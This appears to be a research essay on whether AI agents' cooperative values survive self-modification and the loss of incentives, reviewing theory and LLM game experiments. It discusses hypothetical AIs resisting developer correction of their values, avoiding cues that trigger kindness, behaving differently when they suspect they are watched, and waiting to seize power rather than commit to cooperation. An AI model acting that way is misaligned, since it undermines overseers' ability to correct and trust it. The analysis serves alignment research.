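Suppose an agent's utility is its own payoff plus k times its partner's payoff. Betraying the partner would gain the agent 1 and lose the partner 3, so the agent values betrayal at

1 − 3k.

The agent refuses to betray its partner when k is above one third. At k = 0.5, for example, it values betrayal at −0.5. It could delete its concern for the partner, but it knows that it would then go through with the betrayal. Because it has to decide about the deletion while k is still 0.5, it values the deletion at −0.5 as well and rejects it.

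The same agent would betray its partner for a gain of 2, because 2 − 1.5 is positive, but it can do that without deleting any of its values. Deleting one would only lead it to commit betrayals that it now thinks are not worthwhile. An agent that already acts consistently on its values therefore gains nothing by changing them, unless the change saves effort or affects how others treat it.

This reasoning applies to bad values too. An agent with k = −0.5 would give up 1 to make someone else lose 3, and it would protect its spite just as carefully. An agent that cared about other AI systems but not about humans would have no reason to start caring about humans.

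The argument also assumes that the agent judges the future by its present values. If it chose whatever would leave it most satisfied afterwards, deletion would be attractive, since it would gain 1 and regret nothing. Omohundro describes a chess robot with a register that counts its wins. If the robot wants a high number in the register, it can change the number without playing chess.

Guilt could have the same weakness. In the trust game, a trustee with m = 1.5 gets 2 by honouring trust and the equivalent of 1.5 by betraying it and feeling guilty. If he only wants to avoid the unpleasant feeling, he can delete his guilt, betray the truster and get 3. If he wants the truster to do well, deleting his guilt doesn't help, because the betrayal would still leave her worse off.

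Omohundro allows for three exceptions. An agent might have an odd goal that refers to its own utility function. It might delete a value that takes up a lot of storage if it never expects to use it. For example, an agent that never expected to trade again might delete detailed rules about fair trading. An agent might also change its values to influence other agents, and this exception matters more for cooperation than the other two.

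### When an agent's motives conflict

Omohundro's argument that an agent will preserve its utility function applies to one the agent has already settled on. He expects agents to settle on one because other agents can exploit inconsistencies in their preferences. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep buying tickets without ending up anywhere it likes better. An agent that examines itself can look for all its inconsistencies, including those its competitors haven't found.

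An agent that gives up 1 so that someone else gets 3 gets something it wants, so its kindness isn't an inconsistency of this kind. But an agent can be kind inconsistently, and it then has to decide which of its motives to keep.

This is the basis of Soares's fourth claim in *Niceness is unnatural*, that niceness would probably not survive reflection even if training produced it. He imagines an AI that is kind when it thinks about particular people but recommends ruthless strategies when it thinks about game theory in the abstract. It might decide that the abstract reasoning is correct and replace its kindness with other tools that serve the same purpose.

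Soares also imagines an AI that is nice only when there is a smiling human in front of its camera. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.5 to the payoff of a person on camera and no weight to anyone else's. It can give up 1 to bring someone 3. When the person is on camera, helping is worth 0.5 to the AI, so it helps. While the camera is off, the AI values that same act at −1, so it would give up anything less than 1 to stop the camera from coming on and leading it to help. People do something similar when they cross the road to avoid a beggar.

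An AI that noticed this conflict could make itself consistent by giving everyone a weight of 0.5, zero, or a compromise of 0.25. At 0.25, it would no longer help anyone in this situation, because 3 × 0.25 is less than 1. Its choice might depend on whether the camera happened to be on when it rewrote itself.

When an agent reflects on conflicting motives, the strongest one does not always win. Soares gives the example of someone who enjoys being snide about a rival group but has a slight doubt about it, and stops after thinking it over. He also mentions people who read some philosophy and become committed nihilists. He accepts that his AI examples are each implausible, but uses them to argue that small differences in how an agent resolves its conflicts can greatly change what it does.

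That is a good reason not to assume that kindness would survive, but it doesn't show that kindness would usually lose. In the snideness example, reflection makes someone kinder. An agent that knew how unpredictable the result of reflection could be would also have a reason to proceed slowly. Omohundro expects agents to deliberate carefully before they modify themselves.

### What the agent has internalized

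Omohundro's argument applies to an agent with one settled goal, while Soares's applies to an agent with a mixture of motives and reflexes.

| What the agent has internalized | What it does when cooperation stops paying | What it does when it can rewrite itself |
|---|---|---|
| A settled end, such as its partner's welfare | Keeps cooperating | Protects the value |
| One motive among several | Cooperates unless another motive is stronger | May strengthen the motive or drop it |
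| A reflex tied to cues, such as a smiling face | Responds whenever the cue appears | May extend the reflex, remove it or avoid the cue |
| A policy that it holds only because it is useful | Stops once it notices | Drops the policy |

Bear and Rand's agents cooperated only to save effort, so their cooperation was a policy rather than a value. The child with an adopted brother first helped him because of a cue, but if she came to love him for himself, she would not want to remove that love.

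Even if an agent keeps valuing cooperation for its own sake, that may do little for people without power. The agent might value cooperation only while most of its group cooperates, like the internalizers that Odouard and colleagues simulated. If it no longer had any equals, it could keep that value unchanged, but the condition might never be met.

### Learning where a value came from

An agent that examines its values may also discover why it has them. Evolutionary debunking arguments use the evolutionary origin of a value to question whether anyone is justified in holding it. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates these arguments with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that she took a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief could still be true, but she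 no longer has any justification for it. Joyce argues that humans make moral judgements because the capacity to do so fostered cooperation. If so, we can explain those judgements without assuming that any of them are true.

The philosopher Sharon Street directed a similar argument against realism, the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks or wants. One of her examples is the judgement that people have a reason to repay good treatment, which she traces to reciprocity. Selection would have favoured this judgement whether or not it was true, because of how it made people behave. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) compares realists to sailors who set out for Bermuda but let the wind and tides steer, so that they would arrive only by luck.

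Street challenges the plausible idea that careful thought could correct selection's influence on values, arguing that people can assess a value only by relying on their other values, which selection has also shaped. Realists could instead claim that selection favoured people who could perceive moral truths, but she considers this a worse scientific explanation, since the effects of moral judgements on behaviour are enough to explain them. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends realism by arguing that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if a particular normative claim is true and the other side if it is false.

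Street thinks value depends on the attitudes of those who value things, so she does not conclude that people should abandon their values. On one version of this view, a person's judgement is correct if it would survive scrutiny in light of her other values. Someone who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment may therefore be mistaken, but learning why she cares about her friends gives her no reason to stop caring. This is less reassuring about AI, because an agent that started with different values could scrutinise them just as carefully and never arrive at kindness.

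Debunking arguments also have less force against desires than against beliefs. If a pill had made someone fond of baobab trees, learning this would not show that she was mistaken about the trees. An agent that helps people because it believes morality objectively requires this could lose its reason to help if that belief were debunked, but an agent that simply wants people to do well does not rely on the belief.

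An agent would also be inconsistent if it dropped its kindness only because selection produced it, since selection produced its concern for its own survival too. According to Dale and Saad, the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoistic values but not universal benevolence. Their argument requires benevolence to have some source other than selection, such as reason. That is harder to defend given Street's point that reasoning about values has to start from values a person already has.

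People can learn what selection favoured without changing what they want. Those who learn about evolution don't usually adopt reproductive success as their goal. Many men, for example, could have far more children by donating sperm than by raising a family, but few who understand this try to have as many as possible.

AI systems might react differently. Dale and Saad point out that an AI would know that humans had shaped its values, and that humans often influence others' values for reasons unrelated to truth. It might respond like a child who doubts her strict religious upbringing but waits until she has left home to explore those doubts. An AI could also learn to apply debunking arguments too widely. If it learned to reject prejudice against animals because it came from tribal instincts, it might reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason.

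Developers probably couldn't prevent this by hiding the arguments, because a capable system could find them or work them out. Dale and Saad therefore think it is safer for an AI to change its values too little than too much. A bad response to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, and even a correct response would not make a dangerous one safe. They still want human overseers to be able to correct an AI's mistakes, which is difficult because an agent that resists bad arguments against its good values may also resist its developers' attempts to correct its bad values.

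Dale and Saad suggest giving power to a group of AI systems with different moral outlooks and letting the group act only when most or all members agree. An argument that misled one member would then be less likely to change what the group did. The proposal is untested, and they acknowledge that it suits only situations where waiting is safe, which would exclude driving on a motorway.

### Choosing to be trustworthy

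An agent that doesn't care about others might still have a reason to make itself cooperative. The philosopher David Gauthier argued this in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared straightforward maximisers, who cheat whenever they expect to gain, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return, even if cheating would gain them more. He assumed that people can recognise one another's dispositions better than chance, though not perfectly.

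Suppose half of a population is constrained. When two constrained players meet in the donation game, they recognise each other and cooperate 80% of the time. When a straightforward player meets a constrained one, the straightforward player fools the other 20% of the time. In all other encounters, both players defect and get nothing. Constrained players then average 0.7 per encounter and straightforward players 0.3. In this evenly split population, constrained players do better as long as they recognise each other more than twice as often as straightforward players fool them.

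This resembles selection for visible guilt, except that the agent foresees the advantage and chooses the disposition itself. The philosopher Derek Parfit objected that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it later, when cheating would be safe. The objection matters less for an agent that can rewrite its motives, because once it values cooperation, it has a new reason to cooperate.

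Omohundro's third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, works the same way. An agent could add a desire for retribution to its utility function and show this to others, who would then be afraid to harm it. So an agent that modifies itself to influence others might give itself spiteful values as readily as honest ones.

As with visible guilt, a cooperative disposition loses its advantage if partners can't refuse to deal with a cheat. An agent choosing its disposition again would then choose to cheat. Gauthier accepted that his theory does not protect animals and others who cannot cooperate for mutual benefit.

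An agent that had installed a lasting value would not want to reconsider it, because it would judge any alternative by that value. Its partners therefore have reason to insist on a lasting value. Suppose they can tell whether an agent's disposition is permanent, and will deal with the agent only if it is. The agent would gain 20 in total from dealing with them, but could seize 30 if it became powerful without a lasting value. It does better to install the value and take the 20 if it can become powerful only with their help, but to wait for the 30 if it will become powerful anyway.

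People could use this to influence an AI only while it needed something from them, and only if they could verify what it had installed. They would also need to be careful about which value they accepted, because a permanent disposition to cooperate with anyone who can cooperate in return would not cover them once they had nothing to offer.

### External pressure on values the agent endorses

Reflective stability makes an agent that fully endorses its kindness unlikely to remove that value. But the agent may still lose to rivals that devote no resources to people, or developers may replace it.

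Other agents could also give a kind agent a reason to care less. Suppose a rival threatens to make people lose 30 unless an agent with k = 0.5 hands over 10. The agent values the people's loss at 15, so it hands over the 10. If it had already reduced k to 0.3, it would have valued their loss at only 9 and refused. A rival that could see this would have had no reason to make the threat.

By its original values, the agent would have saved 10 without harming anyone. But k would then be below one third, so the agent would start betraying people whenever it could gain 1 by making them lose 3. By its original values, each such betrayal is worth −0.5, so reducing its concern would be worthwhile if it expected fewer than 20 betrayals for every threat it avoided. It would do better to keep k at 0.5 and add a strong, visible aversion to giving in to threats. That would deter the rival just as well,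 and the agent would still refuse these betrayals.

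## Testing whether AI cooperation outlasts its incentives

Testing whether cooperation outlasts its benefits is most informative when researchers control how the agent came to cooperate. Researchers can train copies of an AI model under different incentives and study how their values develop, an experiment nobody can run on children.

### Training agents and then removing the reason

Suppose researchers train copies of one language model in the donation game and score each copy only on its own payoff. Some copies play with tit-for-tat partners whom they meet again with probability 0.9, so training rewards cooperation. Others play just as many rounds but get a new partner every time, so training rewards defection. The researchers also keep some copies that they don't train on the game.

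They then stop the training and offer every copy the same choice. Each can give up 1 point so that a stranger gains 3, in a single round where the stranger can't return the favour or punish a refusal. Suppose 70% of the copies trained with lasting partners help, compared with 10% of those trained with new partners and 40% of the untrained copies. The gap between the two trained groups is 60 percentage points, but rewarding cooperation accounts for only 30 of them, because 40% of the untrained copies also helped.

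The researchers could also remove one part of the incentive at a time, by announcing the last round, hiding the copies' identities or taking away the partner's power to punish. If the copies still cooperated in the last round but stopped when anonymous, they would probably be cooperating to protect their reputations.

The model's weights have to stay fixed during the test, since further training could remove kindness that lowered the score. The copies can still learn from experience that the incentive is gone, because their prompts can include results from earlier rounds.

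Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand used a similar design with people in *Habits of Virtue* (2016). Subjects first played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in an environment that either supported cooperation or didn't, and then all played single-round games. Those from the cooperative environment were more generous and trusting, and more likely to punish selfishness. The effect was strongest among people who relied on intuition, which fits Bear and Rand's model of cooperation as a way to avoid the effort of deliberating. But people who have just cooperated successfully for a session may carry on out of habit for a few more games, so the experiment doesn't show that the subjects had acquired a lasting value.

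### Other reasons to keep cooperating

An AI model might also keep helping without valuing cooperation or the stranger's welfare:

- It may be imitating the human text it learned from. The untrained copies show how much of the helping this explains.
- It may be acting out of habit. In that case it would probably keep giving up points even if the stranger gained nothing from them.
- It may not have noticed the change. Researchers can put another copy in the same situation and ask what each choice would earn.
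- It may suspect a test, and expect that somebody will reward or retrain it according to what it does.

A model's suspicion that it is being watched is the hardest of these to rule out. Many textbooks describe the prisoner's dilemma, so a model may recognise one and guess that researchers will read its answer, even if it is told the answer is anonymous. Its cooperation could then still be instrumental, like that of a human subject who believes God is watching. Researchers could hide the choice inside ordinary work, for example by giving a coding agent the chance to free up computing time that another team needs. If the model helped much less often there than in an obvious game, its cooperation in the game would be poor evidence that it values cooperation for its own sake.

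### What further training does to cooperation

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi fine-tuned a language model to behave morally, continuing its training on a narrow task, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some versions of the training penalised defecting against a partner who had cooperated, while others rewarded the two players' combined payoff. Some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games, and moral training could undo a selfish strategy the model had learned earlier.

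This shows that cooperation can spread beyond the game in which a model learned it. But the training rewarded moral choices directly, as a parent might praise a child for sharing, rather than making cooperation useful for getting something else. Success in other games also doesn't show what the model would do if it knew nobody would reward moral choices again.

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) examined the effects of ordinary training instead. It compared versions of seven families of openly available models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters each, at three stages: after pretraining alone, after added training on demonstrations of good answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds, with a prompt saying that there was always a 99% chance of another round.

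In a three-player donation game where models could see up to forty past rounds, the pretrained models cooperated about 54% of the time. Models trained on demonstrations cooperated about 14% of the time, and those trained further about 10%. Better calculation doesn't explain this drop, since a 99% chance of another round made cooperation easy to sustain, and the more trained models earned fewer points on average than the pretrained ones.

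However, the pretrained models may not have been especially kind. Choosing randomly between two options would lead to cooperation half the time, and the models' cooperation rate barely changed when cooperation became more or less beneficial. But their choices weren't random in every game. When a project succeeded only if enough players joined, the models joined about 87% of the time.

Post-trained models also cooperated less when they could see more of the past. Showing models the last forty rounds instead of the last two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in pretrained models, 8 points in models trained on demonstrations and 11 points in models trained further. Liu and colleagues suggest that players may stop cooperating after a defection and then react to each other's refusals to cooperate. Their results count against the idea that training a model to be a helpful assistant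 generally makes it more cooperative, at least among small models.

### When the prompt announces the last round

In Affonso's comparison of 25 models, the prompt stated how many rounds each game would last. A model that cooperated only to encourage later cooperation therefore had no reason to cooperate in the last round. People usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time then.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through the ninth round of ten-round games, but never in the tenth. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation also dropped to zero. This strongly suggests that their earlier cooperation was instrumental. It also shows that the prompt gave a model enough information to recognize the last round.

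Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth round, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 58.9% of the time. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a terminal value for these models, but also that they may just not tend to reason backwards from the end of a game. A model doesn't need to reason backwards to see why it should defect in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, though, because defecting scores higher whatever the partner does.

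If Opus 4.6 values something here, it is probably fair exchange rather than its partner's welfare. It cooperated 92.8% of the time after a partner cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after a partner defected. Its opponents were simple programs, some of which always defected, so it may have cooperated in the last round with nearly every program that was still cooperating. The most advanced models each played every combination of game and opponent only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

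Liu and colleagues also told their models either that a round was the last or that there was a 99% chance of another. The models made single choices after seeing the same invented histories, and cooperated more than in the long games. In the donation game, they cooperated on average 61% of the time in the last round and 64% when another round was almost certain. The difference was larger in a game about sharing a limited resource, where restraint was 44% in the last round and 59% when another was almost certain. The increase in that game was 25 points among the models with the most training and 6 points among the pretrained ones.

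The small difference in the donation game could mean that the models valued cooperation for its own sake, but a model that ignored the sentence about the future would behave the same way. The two prompts also differed in more than the number of rounds left. The prompt about continuing said that later players would see the choice and told the model to maximise its long-run points.

### Single encounters and weaker enforcement

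In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six language models to maximise their own points, both in single-round games and in versions of those games with added reasons to cooperate. In the single-round games, the five newer models defected almost every time, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games.

On a scale where universal defection scores 0% and full cooperation 100%, the models averaged 7% in these single rounds. Giving each game an 80% chance of continuing with the same partner raised the average to 59%. When the models changed partners but could see their partners' past conduct, it rose to only 23% or 32%, depending on how much of the past they could see. A mediator who could choose for the players raised it to 70%, and enforceable contracts raised it to 80%. The models most often justified their choices by citing their own payoff.

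Most of this cooperation was evidently instrumental, but that doesn't show the models lacked other values. Their instructions were to pursue their own points, and a model that valued cooperation might still follow those instructions in a game, as a kind actor can play a villain.

Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma hardly changed when Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round from 70% to 90%. In their version, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, so reciprocity is worthwhile whenever that chance is above one half. The result therefore doesn't show that the models were indifferent to the future. A trial at 20% would have been more informative, because models calculating their own payoff should then have defected.

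In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had models play a public goods game without giving them a goal. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, each receiving 20 tokens per round. They chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without such powers, then decided how much to contribute to their group's pool. Each pool grew by 60% and was shared equally among the group's members. If all seven copies were in one group, a contributor got back only about 0.23 of each token it gave, although everyone did better when everyone contributed.

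The study compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. It defined a free rider as a player that contributes at most 5 tokens.

| Model | Type | Average contribution | Share of free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
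| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

People in a similar experiment contributed 18.3. The o1-mini copies joined the group without sanctions 72% of the time, and one explained that contributing nothing there would maximise its payoff. A Llama copy justified its full contribution partly by saying that a larger pool would raise its own payoff, although each extra token it contributed lowered that payoff. Its generosity may therefore have come from a mistake. The models are now old, and the o1-preview figures come from a single run. In *CoopEval*, the newer models without extended reasoning also defected, so reasoning can't be the only cause of defection.

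Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested how anonymity affects cooperation in five small open models playing single-round prisoner's dilemmas. The prompt told a model either that future opponents would see its choice or that nobody would record it. The three reasoning models cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often when told their choice would be seen, and the other two 3.9 points more often.

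Secrecy affected the ordinary models less, but this may be because they responded weakly to what was happening in the game, not because they had firmer values. They cooperated about as often with partners who exploited them as with generous partners, and Llama cooperated more after a partner had betrayed it than after both had cooperated. The reasoning models responded more strongly, and in private they sometimes defected more against partners with the best possible reputation than against those with a slightly worse one.

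*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared cooperation with one lasting partner to cooperation with a succession of partners. People in an earlier experiment cooperated 56.1% of the time with lasting partners but 28.5% with changing ones. Among five small open models, Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions, Gemma's rate fell from 93% with a lasting partner to 88% with changing ones, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%.

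This is weak evidence that the models valued cooperation. The cooperative choice was always "Blue", selected by answering "B", so a model with only a bias toward that letter would have looked perfectly cooperative. The model with changing partners also faced an opponent without memory, so the two conditions differed in more than the length of the relationship. Gao and Raffo report that their data did not meet the assumptions of the statistical tests they considered.

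### Paying when nobody benefits

An agent that cares about others has no reason to give something up if nobody gains from it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) includes such a case. In its game, six copies of a model start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, all players keep what they have left; otherwise, a disaster destroys everyone's savings with probability p. The pool never pays anything back, so contributing helps nobody when p is 0.

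Each player ends up with 20 units if everyone contributes an equal share of the target, and with 40(1 − p) on average if nobody contributes. So reaching the target is worthwhile on average only when p is above one half. At p = 0 there is no disaster to prevent, and contributing only loses the player money.

Four of the five models nevertheless contributed at p = 0. Huynh and colleagues then used a plainer prompt and added that the player's own final payoff was all that mattered:

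| Model | Average contribution at p = 0 | With the goal stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 |

The plainer prompt alone made little difference. It removed the name "climate account" and the statement that the group "must" reach the target, but the same four models still contributed about 18 units or more. Once they knew what to aim for, Claude and Gemini almost stopped contributing and Qwen contributed much less. These three had probably assumed that the task required them to contribute. Huynh and colleagues suggest that post-training may encourage models to contribute their share unless told otherwise, but they did not test this.

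Understanding the payoffs did not always change what the models did. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly gave the right answer when asked whether contributing or keeping the money had the higher payoff at a given risk, but they contributed almost the same amount at 10% risk as at 90%. Strong caution could explain this, since a very cautious agent might contribute to avoid even a small risk of losing everything, but it can't explain contributing at zero risk.

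Some models kept contributing after the pool had reached its target. When five programs each contributed the maximum, Grok added an average of 16.2 more units after that point and Qwen added 8.1, while the other three added almost nothing. The prompt did not show the running total, so arithmetic mistakes may explain part of the waste.

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, argue that such cooperation comes from predicting text. A model can learn what cooperation looks like by predicting how people describe a bargain, without gaining or losing anything from the bargain itself. They attribute a model's unusual cooperativeness to pretraining rather than to its training as a helpful assistant, which is a common explanation. They cite a study of one game in which the pretrained version of Llama-3-8B had a stronger cooperative tendency than the instruction-trained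 version. The results in *COOPSHIFT* point the same way across seven model families, although they are hard to interpret because choices in its donation game were nearly random.

Their own experiment involved 540 agents from three model families, in groups of four that drew supplies from a shared store over eight periods. In one version, each agent began with a reserve of 50 units and paid 20 per period, so it had to draw an average of at least 13.75 to avoid bankruptcy. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 drew an average of 13.4, and 13 of these 60 agents went bankrupt. Their restraint did not help the other agents, because the program granted every request in full and no agent's withdrawals affected another's payoff.

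Downes and colleagues think that the agents followed the familiar story of a shared resource rather than their actual payoffs. But the prompt described a shared store, so an agent that believed it and cared about its group might also have held back. Downes and colleagues accept that the result is only suggestive.

In another version, where the payoffs had no lasting consequences, the Claude agents drew 17.7 units more in the last period than in the middle of the game. This looks like instrumental cooperation ending when its incentive did, yet Affonso found that the same model still cooperated in most final rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The two results may be compatible, because cooperating in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma still benefits the partner, while leaving supplies in a store that nobody will use again helps nobody.

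### Which studies remove an incentive from trained agents

Most of these experiments vary the incentives described to a model that someone else trained. Its training may have included similar incentives, but the experimenters didn't control whether it did.

| Study | What changes in the test | Did the experimenters first train agents under that incentive? |
|---|---|---|
| Peysakhovich and Rand | Repeated games give way to single rounds | Yes, with people |
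| Tennant and colleagues | The model plays other games | Partly: they rewarded moral choices directly, and did not make cooperation useful for something else |
| Liu and colleagues | The prompt announces a last round | No, they compared stages of existing models |
| Affonso | The game reaches its announced end | No |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Repetition, reputation, mediators or contracts are present or absent | No |
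| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Agents can join a group without punishment or rewards | No |
| Jung and colleagues | Choices are public or anonymous | No |
| Gao and Raffo | Partners stay or change | No |
| Huynh and colleagues | Contributing stops helping anyone | No |
| Downes and colleagues | Payoffs have lasting consequences or none | No |

The experiments that selected strategies or prompts over many generations do not fill this gap, because they left the models' values unchanged.

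### What the full experiment could not settle

Even if the copies that trained with lasting partners kept helping powerless strangers, they might not be giving up anything they wanted, because they might not care about points. Training a model to maximise its own score might make it want points, or might only teach it how to answer this kind of prompt. Researchers could test this by offering it the chance to discard a point for no reason. If it refused but gave up a point to help a stranger, it would probably care about points, though less than about helping.

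The size of the sacrifice matters too, as it did for guilt in the trust game. Researchers could increase how much the copy gives up by helping until it stopped, but they could never offer it as much as it might gain by seizing power in the real world. They could tell the copy that it had such power, but a capable model might doubt them and couldn't be sure until it tried to use that power.

The experiment would also not show that rewarding cooperation can create a value from nothing. Every copy would start with whatever it had learned from human writing, so the training might only strengthen a concern that was already there. The untrained copies would show how often the original model helps, but not whether training could produce the same concern without that starting point. Testing this would require agents that had never learned from human text, as in the test of Byrnes's claim. These agents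 might be too simple to understand that the incentive had gone, and their behaviour might reveal little about language models.
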